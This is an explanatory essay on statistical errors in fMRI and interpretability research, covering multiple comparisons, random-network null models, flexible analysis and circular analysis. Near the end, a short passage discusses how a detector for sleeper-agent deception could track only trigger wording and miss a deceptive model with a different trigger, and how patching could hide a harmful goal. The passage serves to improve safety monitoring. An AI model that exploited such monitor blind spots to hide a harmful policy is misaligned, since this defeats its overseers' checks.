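In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner and gave it a task meant for human volunteers. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what those people were feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest. The team tested each voxel for a difference in signal between the two at a threshold of p < 0.001, which *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes as the common standard in early fMRI studies.

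Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the threshold, and several of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. The journal version by Bennett and colleagues reports another cluster in the spinal column. Chance alone should produce about eight false positives at that threshold, but 16 is not surprising. The software blends each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives come in clumps and their number varies a lot from scan to scan.

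The team then applied two kinds of correction. One controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive anywhere in the whole set of tests. For m independent tests of effects that do not exist, each with threshold α:

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

With α = 0.001 and m = 8,064, the rate is 99.97%. The simplest way to bring it down to 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, as the GWAS threshold does. A voxel in the salmon scan would then need p < 0.000006.

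The other correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. In the usual procedure, the researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no higher than 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k results. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 voxels have p-values below 0.001. Chance would produce at most about ten of these, or 5%, so the procedure accepts all 200. A Bonferroni correction would accept only the voxels with p < 0.000005. Controlling the false discovery rate finds more real effects but also accepts some false ones.

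When there is no real effect to find, every positive result is false, so the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are the same. No voxel in the salmon survived correction for either rate, even when the team raised the permitted rate from 5% to 25%.

All the major fMRI software packages offered corrections for multiple comparisons, but many researchers didn't use them. Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used them, as did only 9 of 42 posters at one conference. They suspect that researchers were reluctant to lose statistical power. Many relied instead on a fairly strict threshold plus a minimum cluster size. In a simulation that Bennett and colleagues cite, a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels produced "significant" clusters in pure noise almost every time.

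### When the null model is wrong

The salmon's false positives disappeared when the team corrected for the number of tests. But a correction can fail if it assumes the wrong model of the noise.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary for brain scans because neighbouring voxels carry much of the same signal, so 50,000 voxel tests are not independent. Many researchers therefore test clusters instead, as *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* explains. They keep every voxel that passes an initial "cluster-defining threshold", group the adjacent ones, and test whether each group is larger than chance would produce. This requires a null model of how large clusters get in pure noise, and the most widely used software derived one from mathematical assumptions.

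*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) checked those assumptions against real data. It analysed scans of resting volunteers as though the volunteers had been doing a task, with invented timings. Since there was no task, any significant result was a false positive. Over some three million analyses, corrections for single voxels kept the family-wise error rate below the intended 5%, but corrections for clusters did not. With a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01, the cluster error rate was 50% or more. With a threshold of 0.001, it was much lower but still almost always above 5%.

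A follow-up, *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), attributes the excess false positives to two assumptions in the software. The first is that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve, but in real scans it has a much longer tail. The second is that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain, and it isn't. Both errors make large chance clusters more common than the software predicts. Tightening the final threshold from 5% to 1% should have cut false positives to a fifth of their original number, but across 18,000 analyses it cut them only to about 70%.

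A permutation test avoids these assumptions by building the null model from the data. To compare two groups of people, the researcher reassigns them to groups at random many times and records how large a cluster each shuffle produces. In Eklund and colleagues' analyses, this gave the right error rate for every comparison of two groups. For tests of a single group, the researcher instead flips the sign of each person's result at random, which assumes that errors are symmetric around zero. Real data can violate that assumption, and this version sometimes failed, especially on scans from Oulu in Finland, where signals from a large vein showed up in the same place in many people. The error rate fell to 5% only after the team cleaned the scans and tested for both increases and decreases in signal.

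### How many papers were affected?

The 2016 paper seemed to imply that the problem affected some 40,000 studies, roughly the entire fMRI literature. Nichols soon regretted the number. He estimated in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, that 80% of those papers contained original data, 59% of those corrected for multiple tests, 79% of those tested clusters, and 24% of those used a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 or looser. That leaves about 3,500 papers. By the same figures, another 13,000 had used no correction. The journal first declined to publish a correction, then agreed. In 2018 Eklund and colleagues put the number of affected papers at about 2,500 out of 23,000.

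*Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable* (BrainFacts) notes that the 70% error rate that press reports emphasized came from settings few studies use, and that 10–20% was more typical for tests of a single group. The 70% figure is also the chance of at least one false positive, not the share of positives that are false, as *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Discover, 2016) points out. A study with a dozen strong, real clusters and one spurious one counts as an error in Eklund and colleagues' figures.

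Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, replied that the cluster method fails only with a loose cluster-defining threshold, and that this was already well known. They are right that the serious failures occur with a loose threshold, but the problem was not known well enough if a tenth of published studies still used that setting.

### Random networks as a null model

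If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges mattered for a task and a researcher tested each at p < 0.05, about 1,625 would appear significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.0000015. An edge whose effect is consistent across prompts can meet that threshold with about ten prompts.

However, this correction only screens out edges that have no effect, and most edges probably have a slight effect, even in an untrained network. It is more informative to compare the scores with those the same method gives in an untrained network. Neuroscientists had to use resting volunteers as their baseline, and critics disputed whether a resting brain is a proper null model. Interpretability researchers can instead replace a network's weights with random numbers.

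The idea is older than most circuit research. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tried it on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. The maps could still look plausible after the team had randomised the classifier's weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) lists similar results for probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits, and proposes a formal test. The researcher runs a method on the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness. The researcher then runs the same method on B randomised copies of the network and computes:

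p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.04. The formula adds 1 to the numerator and denominator because the trained network is included in the ranking. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in a ranking with B random networks, so it would come first by luck with probability 1/(B + 1).

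The lowest p-value the test can give is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random networks. With B = 20 it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so twenty random networks are enough to test one whole circuit at the 0.05 level. But the circuit has to beat all twenty, because a single tie raises p to 2/21, or about 0.095.

Testing edges one by one takes far more computation. After a Bonferroni correction, an edge in GPT-2 small needs a p-value of at most 0.05/32,491. The smallest p-value that B random networks can give is 1/(B + 1), so B has to be about 650,000. If scoring all the edges in one random network took a minute, the whole job would take 15 months.

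There is a cheaper way. The researcher scores every edge in each random network but keeps only the highest score from each. An edge in the trained network then gets this p-value:

p = (1 + number of those highest scores that are at least as high as the edge's own) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are again enough. If training made no difference, the trained network would produce a false positive only if its highest score beat the highest scores of all twenty random networks, which has probability 1/21. The test therefore controls the family-wise error rate directly, even if the edges' scores are correlated. Brain imaging researchers do the same when they record the largest cluster from each shuffle. A few edges with erratic scores can raise the threshold for all the others, so it helps to divide each edge's score by its typical size in random networks.

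A more basic problem for circuits is that a network with random weights is too weak a null model. It cannot predict the right name, so patching its edges has no consistent effect on the logit difference. Almost any edge that contributes to the task in GPT-2 small would have a larger effect. For probes, random weights are a much stricter null model.

### Probes on random networks

Méloux and colleagues tried their test on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They trained a simple probe on each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 randomised copies of BERT. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

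The random copies do well because they still receive the words. A review containing "superb" produces different activity from one containing "dreadful", whatever the weights are, and the probe can learn to tell them apart. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a larger sample of sentences might have confirmed that advantage.

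In another experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, and this advantage was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common answer. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already present in the embeddings, the initial representations of the tokens, and remains after they pass through random layers.

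Their last experiment revisited a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activity as it processed their names. Using a small Pythia model, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes on the output of the random layers still explained 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layer they beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. So the layers learn some geography, but most of the probe's success comes from the embeddings.

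### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers often have a language model write a description of each feature and then check whether a model can use the description to predict where the feature is active. Many treat accurate predictions as a sign that the feature is meaningful.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In the larger models, the automated interpretability scores for trained and random networks were very similar. As a control, the team replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn afresh each time a token appeared. The scores then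 dropped almost to chance, which suggests that they had depended on regularities in the text.

Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose that a token's embedding x combines a few active ingredients out of a long list. In symbols, x = Dz, where z gives the amount of each ingredient, mostly zero, and D holds the direction that represents each one. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces:

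Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few ingredients are active, so a sparse autoencoder can find them again. Real layers are also non-linear, but in small experiments, random non-linear layers sometimes made the activity look even sparser than their input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in full-sized models.

The study did find a difference between trained and random networks that the standard scores miss. In trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while most features in random networks respond to only one or a few. The usual scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that sparse autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained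 chess-playing models than from random ones. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on one popular score, but not against sparse autoencoders themselves.

The method of randomising also matters. Heap and colleagues used one version of Pythia with its actual starting weights and another with random weights that had the same average and spread as the trained ones. The second version resembled the trained model more closely, so a researcher who tried only the starting weights could have judged the features too favourably.

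### Random circuits within a trained network

A random network cannot perform the task, so a fairer comparison for a circuit is a random set of edges from the same trained network. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) made this comparison for six published circuits. Two were the GPT-2 small circuits for choosing names and completing years. Two came from very small transformers, one for continuing a repeated sequence and the other for predicting variable names in the documentation of Python code. Researchers knew the correct circuit in advance for the remaining two, which were synthetic, because they had made each one by translating a program into a transformer's weights.

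The team built 100 random circuits at each size by combining random paths from input to output. The circuits for names and years were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's edges. This rules out lucky draws, but it is less impressive than it sounds because those random circuits lack 10% of the edges, and losing one important edge can spoil the result. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, fewer than one random circuit in a thousand would contain all 68 edges that ACDC found for completing years.

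Shi and colleagues also ran three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full network outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the full network.
- **Minimality:** every edge in the circuit matters more than an edge added at random, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges tested.

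| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated sequences | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests when it is exactly right. Both circuits from GPT-2 small, the only full-sized language model in the study, failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the edges in the name circuit and about half of those in the years circuit with little effect on faithfulness. These circuits contain information about how GPT-2 small does the tasks, but they include edges it does not need and omit others it uses. Even if a circuit passed all three tests, other circuits might pass them too.

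### Matching the null model to the claim

Each null model removes something different, so each answers a different question:

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and input text | Did training contribute to the result? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | The embeddings too | Do the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block (a layer's heads and MLP) reset | All the other blocks | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
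| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activity patterns | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its inputs | Could the probe score this well by fitting noise? |
| Random circuit of the same size | The trained network | Does it matter which edges the circuit contains? |

A null model that doesn't match the claim can make a finding look much stronger or weaker than it is. BERT's sentiment probes would easily beat probes trained on shuffled labels, but so would the probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Conversely, a linear probe works equally well on rotated activations, because training can find weights rotated to match. Someone who used rotation as the null model would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to find. Saving compute is rarely a good reason to choose the wrong null model. Méloux and colleagues point out that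 none of these tests requires retraining the network, and that several take a single run or less.

One objection is that random networks are the wrong baseline. They carry information about their inputs, so a probe can correctly detect sentiment in one. When individual words reveal most of the answer, a random network may do so well that a trained one can do only slightly better. And if the aim is only to detect sentiment, it doesn't matter whether the information comes from training or directly from the words.

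Most of this is correct, but it is a reason to state the claim precisely. A researcher who claims that a layer's activity contains information about sentiment needs to outperform a shuffled-label baseline on new data, while claiming that the network *learned* to represent sentiment requires outperforming a network with random weights. If there is little room for improvement, it makes sense to report the size of the gap and its uncertainty, not just whether it was significant. Méloux and colleagues also suggest testing properties that a simple probe cannot recover from the tokens.

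For a safety monitor, where the information comes from can matter a great deal. The triggered and untriggered prompts in the sleeper-agent experiments differ in wording, so even a random network would produce different activity for each. A detector that picked up only the wording would do well in the experiment but could miss a deceptive model with a different trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving the trigger out of the prompts they used to build the detector. A more direct check would be to build the same detector for a copy of the model that never learned the harmful policy and give it the same prompts. If this detector still separated the prompts 99% of the time, its success would have nothing to do with deception.

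## Flexible analysis

A null model shows what chance produces in one analysis. But researchers can analyse most datasets in many reasonable ways, and anyone who tries several and reports only the one that worked will get more false positives than the threshold allows. For example, to test whether hardship and the serotonin transporter gene interact, a researcher has to choose measures of depression and hardship. Border and colleagues used eight measures of depression and five of hardship, which make 40 possible pairs. A researcher with no registered plan could test them all and publish the best result.

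### Researcher degrees of freedom

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to exclude, which conditions to compare and which variables to control for. Flexibility is undisclosed when researchers make these choices after seeing how they affect the result and do not report the alternatives. Undisclosed flexibility is harder to correct for than the number of voxels in a brain scan, because readers cannot adjust for tests they do not know about.

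If the analyses were independent, the formula for the family-wise error rate would apply to them too. With no real effect and a threshold of p < 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be 14% for three analyses, 23% for five and 51% for fourteen. But analyses of the same data are rarely independent. Someone who counts as depressed on one questionnaire will usually count as depressed on another, so tests using the two questionnaires tend to give the same result. If they always did, the second test would add no false positives.

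Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 datasets with no real effect to see how much four common kinds of flexibility matter:

| What the researcher is free to do | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Use either of two correlated outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Test 20 people per group, then add 10 more per group if the result is not significant | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or look for an interaction with it | 11.7% |
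| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

For the three tests in the first row, the formula would give 14%. All four kinds of flexibility together allow up to 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses, and the formula would give 97.5%. The simulated rate is 60.7%, about what 18 independent tests would produce. The formula exaggerates the problem, but a researcher who uses all this freedom will still find a nonexistent effect more than half the time.

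To demonstrate this, the team ran a real experiment in which students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. Those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than the others (p = 0.040). The short write-up left out a third song, several other measures and the fact that the team had checked the results after about every ten participants. It also reported only an analysis that controlled for the age of each student's father. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

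None of this requires dishonesty. In about 30 psychology papers, Simmons and colleagues found that researchers who discarded implausibly fast reactions used cutoffs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and any of these choices is easy to defend. Even a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem if they chose it after looking at the data. Different data might have led to a different analysis, so the false positive rate has to account for every analysis they might have run. Gelman and Loken called this the "garden of forking paths", and Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, applies the idea to experiments on language models.

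### Seventy teams and one dataset

An fMRI study requires many more decisions than a questionnaire. *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds* reports the results of analysing the same fMRI experiment with a wide range of pipelines, or complete sequences of processing steps. Some results were very stable, but in regions throughout the brain the results differed strongly between pipelines. This does not show whether real researchers would choose such different pipelines.

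Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested this in 2020. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people playing a gambling game and asked each team to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, such as whether losing money increases activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The teams used different software, statistical models and thresholds, and did not always agree on where a brain region begins and ends, according to Stanford University's *Complex data workflows contribute to reproducibility crisis in science, Stanford scientists say* (2020). *How one experiment can lead to 70 different conclusions* (2020), an article in Radboud University's magazine Vox, reports that no two teams made exactly the same choices.

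About 84% of the teams said yes to one hypothesis, and almost 95% said no to three others. The teams were more divided on the other five, with roughly a fifth to just over a third saying yes, according to *The Failure of Blobology* (Hanson, 2022). Across all nine hypotheses, two teams picked at random would disagree about 29% of the time.

Russell Poldrack, one of the study's senior authors, said the teams "came to very different conclusions". Hanson puts their agreement at 80%, the average share of teams that gave the more common answer. Both descriptions fit the data, but Poldrack's is more relevant to someone reading the literature, because a published paper normally reports only one team's answer.

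The teams also submitted the statistical maps they had before applying a threshold, and many of these were strongly correlated. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholding caused most of the apparent disagreement. If the threshold is 3, and one team gets a score of 3.2 for a region while another gets 2.8, the first team's map shows a coloured area and the second team's a blank, although the scores are almost the same. In the maps that Taylor and colleagues compared, most teams agreed on where the signal rose and fell and differed mainly in its strength. Thresholded results can also be sensitive to who is in the sample. When Taylor and colleagues removed participants from the same dataset one at a time, losing one person once cut the number of significant clusters by a quarter.

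This is a good argument for publishing the whole map, but the conflicting answers are still a problem. Two maps can correlate well and still give different yes-or-no answers about significance, because significance depends on the overall strength of a signal and correlation ignores it.

Some neuroscientists think the study mostly shows that certain teams made mistakes. Ivan Toni, who was not involved, told Vox that researchers need better training more than they need several groups to re-analyse each result. A later study, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (Yücel, Luke and colleagues, 2025), partly supports his view. In it, 38 teams analysed two datasets from fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen in the brain with near-infrared light. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed on results for the whole group of participants. Agreement was higher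 among teams that were more confident in their analysis, and these teams tended to be more experienced.

Expertise does not always help, though. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested the same social science hypothesis on the same data. A quarter of their estimates were significant and negative, 17% were significant and positive, and most of the rest were not significant. Neither the researchers' competence nor their prior beliefs explained the differences between the estimates.

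### Preregistration and multiverse analysis

Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting the data. It stops researchers from choosing the analysis by its result, so a 5% threshold produces 5% false positives again. Medical researchers preregistered clinical trials long before psychologists adopted the practice. Vaccaro cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies, as one would expect if undisclosed flexibility had been inflating findings.

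But a preregistered plan is still only one plan, so the 70 teams would have disagreed just as much if they had all registered theirs. In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and report the full range of results. A finding that appears in nearly all of these combinations does not depend on one researcher's preferences.

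Deciding which pipelines are reasonable is difficult. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that a multiverse analysis assumes every pipeline is correct. If some are not, the results will look less stable than they are. A researcher could also make a result look more stable by including many nearly identical pipelines.

Both remedies work differently for neural networks, where another analysis takes very little effort. One person with a computer can run a multiverse analysis that would take dozens of brain imaging teams, but can also search hundreds of settings without telling anyone. Vaccaro illustrates the danger with anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 versions of an experiment on language models, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.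 Someone could have selected three models that showed human-like anchoring and presented them as a robustness check.

Preregistration is also harder to trust when an experiment takes only an afternoon. Geneticists cannot know the results from people they have not yet recruited, but an interpretability researcher may have run the analysis privately before registering it. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers who use the template to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried.

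### Choices in circuit discovery

Someone looking for a circuit has at least seven choices to make:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Score | Exact patching, or one of several approximations that use gradients |
| Ablation type | Replace activity with its value on an altered prompt, with an average, or with zero |
| Altered input | Change one name, use three unrelated names, or add random noise |
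| Metric | Logit difference, or the change in the probabilities of all tokens |
| Threshold | Keep a fixed number of edges, or enough to recover a set share of performance |
| Prompts | Templates, wording and number |
| Granularity | Whole heads, single edges, or sparse autoencoder features |

With three options for each of the seven choices, there are 3^7 = 2,187 specifications, or complete sets of choices. Circuit researchers usually want a small, faithful circuit with an explanation that makes sense, rather than a p-value below 0.05, and they can keep adjusting the settings until they find one. If their paper lists only the final settings, readers can't tell how many others they tried. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar habit elsewhere in machine learning, jokingly called "graduate student descent", in which researchers tune poorly documented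 settings until a benchmark score improves.

Researchers have known for several years that such settings matter. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Nanda, released in 2023, as evidence that results can depend on how the researcher disturbs the network. In 2024 Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that measures of faithfulness were very sensitive to seemingly minor changes in method. They concluded that a faithfulness score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

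Méloux and colleagues then ran seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to see how the circuits themselves change. They compared each circuit with the median circuit, a central example from the same seven. The table gives the Jaccard index for each comparison. EAP stands for edge attribution patching. The EAP-IG versions average the gradient over several steps between either the two inputs or the two sets of internal activations, while "clean-corrupted" averages it over just the two endpoints.

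| Score | How prompts are combined | Replacement value | Completing years | Choosing names | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Altered prompt | 0.417 | 0.286 | 0.536 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | Sum | Altered prompt | 0.098 | 0.125 | 0.531 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Median | Altered prompt | 0.086 | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Average | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.960 |
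| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Average at each position | 0.298 | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | Sum | Altered prompt | 0.571 | 0.182 | 1.000 |
| Clean-corrupted | Sum | Altered prompt | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.577 |

The lowest figures come from very small circuits. The 0.071 comes from comparing a circuit of nine edges with a median circuit of six, which share one edge. All seven of these name circuits were also poor, giving a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so it is not surprising that they differ from one another.

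The circuits for completing years are better evidence. Six of the seven had error rates of 19% or 20%, so a researcher could not have chosen between them by error rate. Yet one of the six had ten edges and shared only three of them with the 28-edge median circuit. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits overlapped much more but disagreed with the full model about three-quarters of the time. A circuit can therefore be stable across settings and still describe the model poorly.

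### Mahale's multiverse of one circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied many of these choices at once for the name task in GPT-2 small, taking every option from published software. Before the main run, Mahale publicly registered the plan and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

The grid had 18,480 specifications, which combined seven ways of scoring edges, 22 pairings of ablation type and altered input, two versions of the prompts, five random draws of prompts, four metrics and three thresholds. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, so 7,561 produced a circuit and a claim about it.

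A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. The main version recorded whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few, a moderate number or many components. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

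Here n is the number of specifications that led to a given statement, N is the total number of specifications, and the sum runs over all the statements. The flip rate was 73.2%. If the nine statements that appeared had been equally common, the rate would have been about 89%.

The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of the specifications, was that the circuit lies in early layers and is spread over many components. The next, produced by 28.5%, was that it lies in late layers and has few components. Mahale's claim that the two contradict each other is only partly true, because they mostly describe circuits of very different sizes. Every circuit with 10,000 edges, nearly a third of the network, led to the "early layers" statement, and these circuits account for two-thirds of the specifications that produced it. The ten most important edges could easily lie in late layers while most of the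 top 10,000 lie in early ones.

Mahale's controls address this by comparing only specifications that have something in common:

| Specifications compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, comparing location only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The choice of metric matters more than any other single setting in the grid, but circuit size, which results from the settings, matters even more. The discovered circuits agree with each other more often than random circuits of the same size do, so they contain real information about the network. Mahale also found that circuits from different specifications agree on which prompts they get right barely more often than chance, so they are unlikely to all be the same mechanism described in different ways.

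The 27.5% figure understates the problem for circuits small enough to be useful. Over a third of the circuits had 5,000 or 10,000 edges, and at each of those sizes every circuit led to the same statement, probably because circuits that large include most of the network's components. Mahale's breakdown by size implies that, without these large circuits, two circuits of the same size lead to different statements about 45% of the time, compared with 70% for random circuits.

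Drawing different prompts made almost no difference to the flip rate, which was still 73.1% when the prompts were the same. This does not conflict with Méloux and colleagues' finding that circuits are unstable when prompts are resampled, because many edges can change without moving a circuit from late layers to early ones.

These percentages may not generalise, because they come from one author's study of one small model on one task. More than half of the specifications produced no circuit. Nearly 78% of specifications dropped out for the metric that tests how well a circuit works alone, but only 0.3% for the metric that tests how much worse the model performs without the circuit. As a result, 52% of the remaining specifications used the second metric, instead of the intended 25%. The grid also gives every combination equal weight, although researchers probably use some far more than others.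 Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m, a small model from another family, but has not yet reported results.

The software lacks some methods that researchers could reasonably use, and adding them could lower the flip rate if their results agreed with the most common statement. The rate is therefore not necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale regards it as one because of the missing methods.

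### When different settings ask different questions

Two analyses can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose an attention head produces the same output on every prompt and later layers depend on that output. Setting it to zero (zero ablation) ruins the model's answer, so the head looks essential, but replacing it with the head's output on an altered prompt (patching) changes nothing, so the head looks irrelevant. Zero ablation tests whether the model needs the head at all, while patching tests whether the head carries the information that differs between the two prompts.

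Méloux and colleagues also found that when they altered prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, the circuit they identified depended on how much noise they added. A small amount reveals which components respond to slight changes in the input, and these need not be the same components that respond to the drastic changes caused by a large amount.

The objection holds for ablation types, altered inputs and metrics, and some of the 73.2% must come from specifications that address different questions. But it does not apply to the approximations used to score edges. Four rows of the Llama table differ only in how they approximate the effect of replacing an edge's signal with its value on the altered prompt. On the year-completion task, their overlap with the median circuit ranges from 0.098 to 0.571. All four approximations estimate the same quantity, so at least some of them must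 be wrong. A researcher can compute the exact effects for a sample of edges and see which approximation comes closest.

For the other choices, researchers can address the problem by stating in the claim which question they asked. "GPT-2 small chooses names in its late layers" implies that the result holds under any reasonable settings, and Mahale's results give good reason to doubt that. Another researcher can check a narrower claim, such as "Of the ten edges that matter most when a new name replaces the repeated one, most are in late layers."

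Being this specific is especially important when a safety claim depends on finding no effect. If a model pursues a harmful goal on both the original and the altered prompt, the components that represent the goal may behave the same way on both. Patching those components between the prompts would then show no effect, however much the goal influences the model's answers.

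## Circular analysis

Circular analysis means using the same data to select a result and to measure its size. The noise that helped a result get selected also inflates the measurement. Trying many analyses and reporting the best one has this effect, but a single analysis that the researchers describe openly can have it too.

Suppose researchers scan 20 people, give each an anxiety questionnaire, and correlate the scores with activity in each of 10,000 voxels. If the data are pure noise and the voxels are independent, the largest positive correlation will typically be about 0.75, and a plot of that voxel's activity against anxiety will look convincing. In 20 new people, the same voxel's correlation will be zero on average, with a 95% chance of lying between −0.44 and 0.44.

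A Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons would usually prevent a false discovery here, because it requires a correlation of about 0.83. But it doesn't correct the estimate of an effect's size. If the true correlation in some voxels is 0.5, the few that pass must show at least 0.83 in this sample. The researchers would correctly conclude that those voxels are related to anxiety but overestimate how strongly. This is the winner's curse again, with thousands of voxels tested in each study. A stricter correction would make the overestimate worse.

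### Impossibly high correlations

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked why so many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality or emotion. One study gave a figure of 0.96 for proneness to anxiety and a region's response to angry speech. Correlations this high are suspicious because both measurements are noisy. The reliability of a measure is how well its results agree when researchers repeat it on the same people, and it limits the correlation they can expect to see:

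expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality questionnaires at about 0.8 and that of fMRI at about 0.7. With those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between a personality trait and brain activity should produce a correlation of only about 0.74. A single study might exceed that by luck, but many studies reported higher correlations.

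The team found 55 papers with 274 significant correlations of this kind and asked the authors how they had calculated them. It received replies about 53 papers. In 28 of these, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the trait, and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. To show the effect of this procedure, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks over ten trading days. The stocks whose correlation with the temperature passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87.

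Selection can also produce more elaborate patterns. In a study of jealousy, activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another region showed the reverse. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced the same contrast.

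Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended the criticised studies, some of which Lieberman had co-written. They argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a single valid test, and that the reported values only describe its results. They also argued that noise alone would rarely produce such large correlations at typical sample sizes, and estimated the inflation at only about 0.12. *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (Nichols and Poline, 2009) called the criticism overstated and said it cast suspicion on sound statistical tests.

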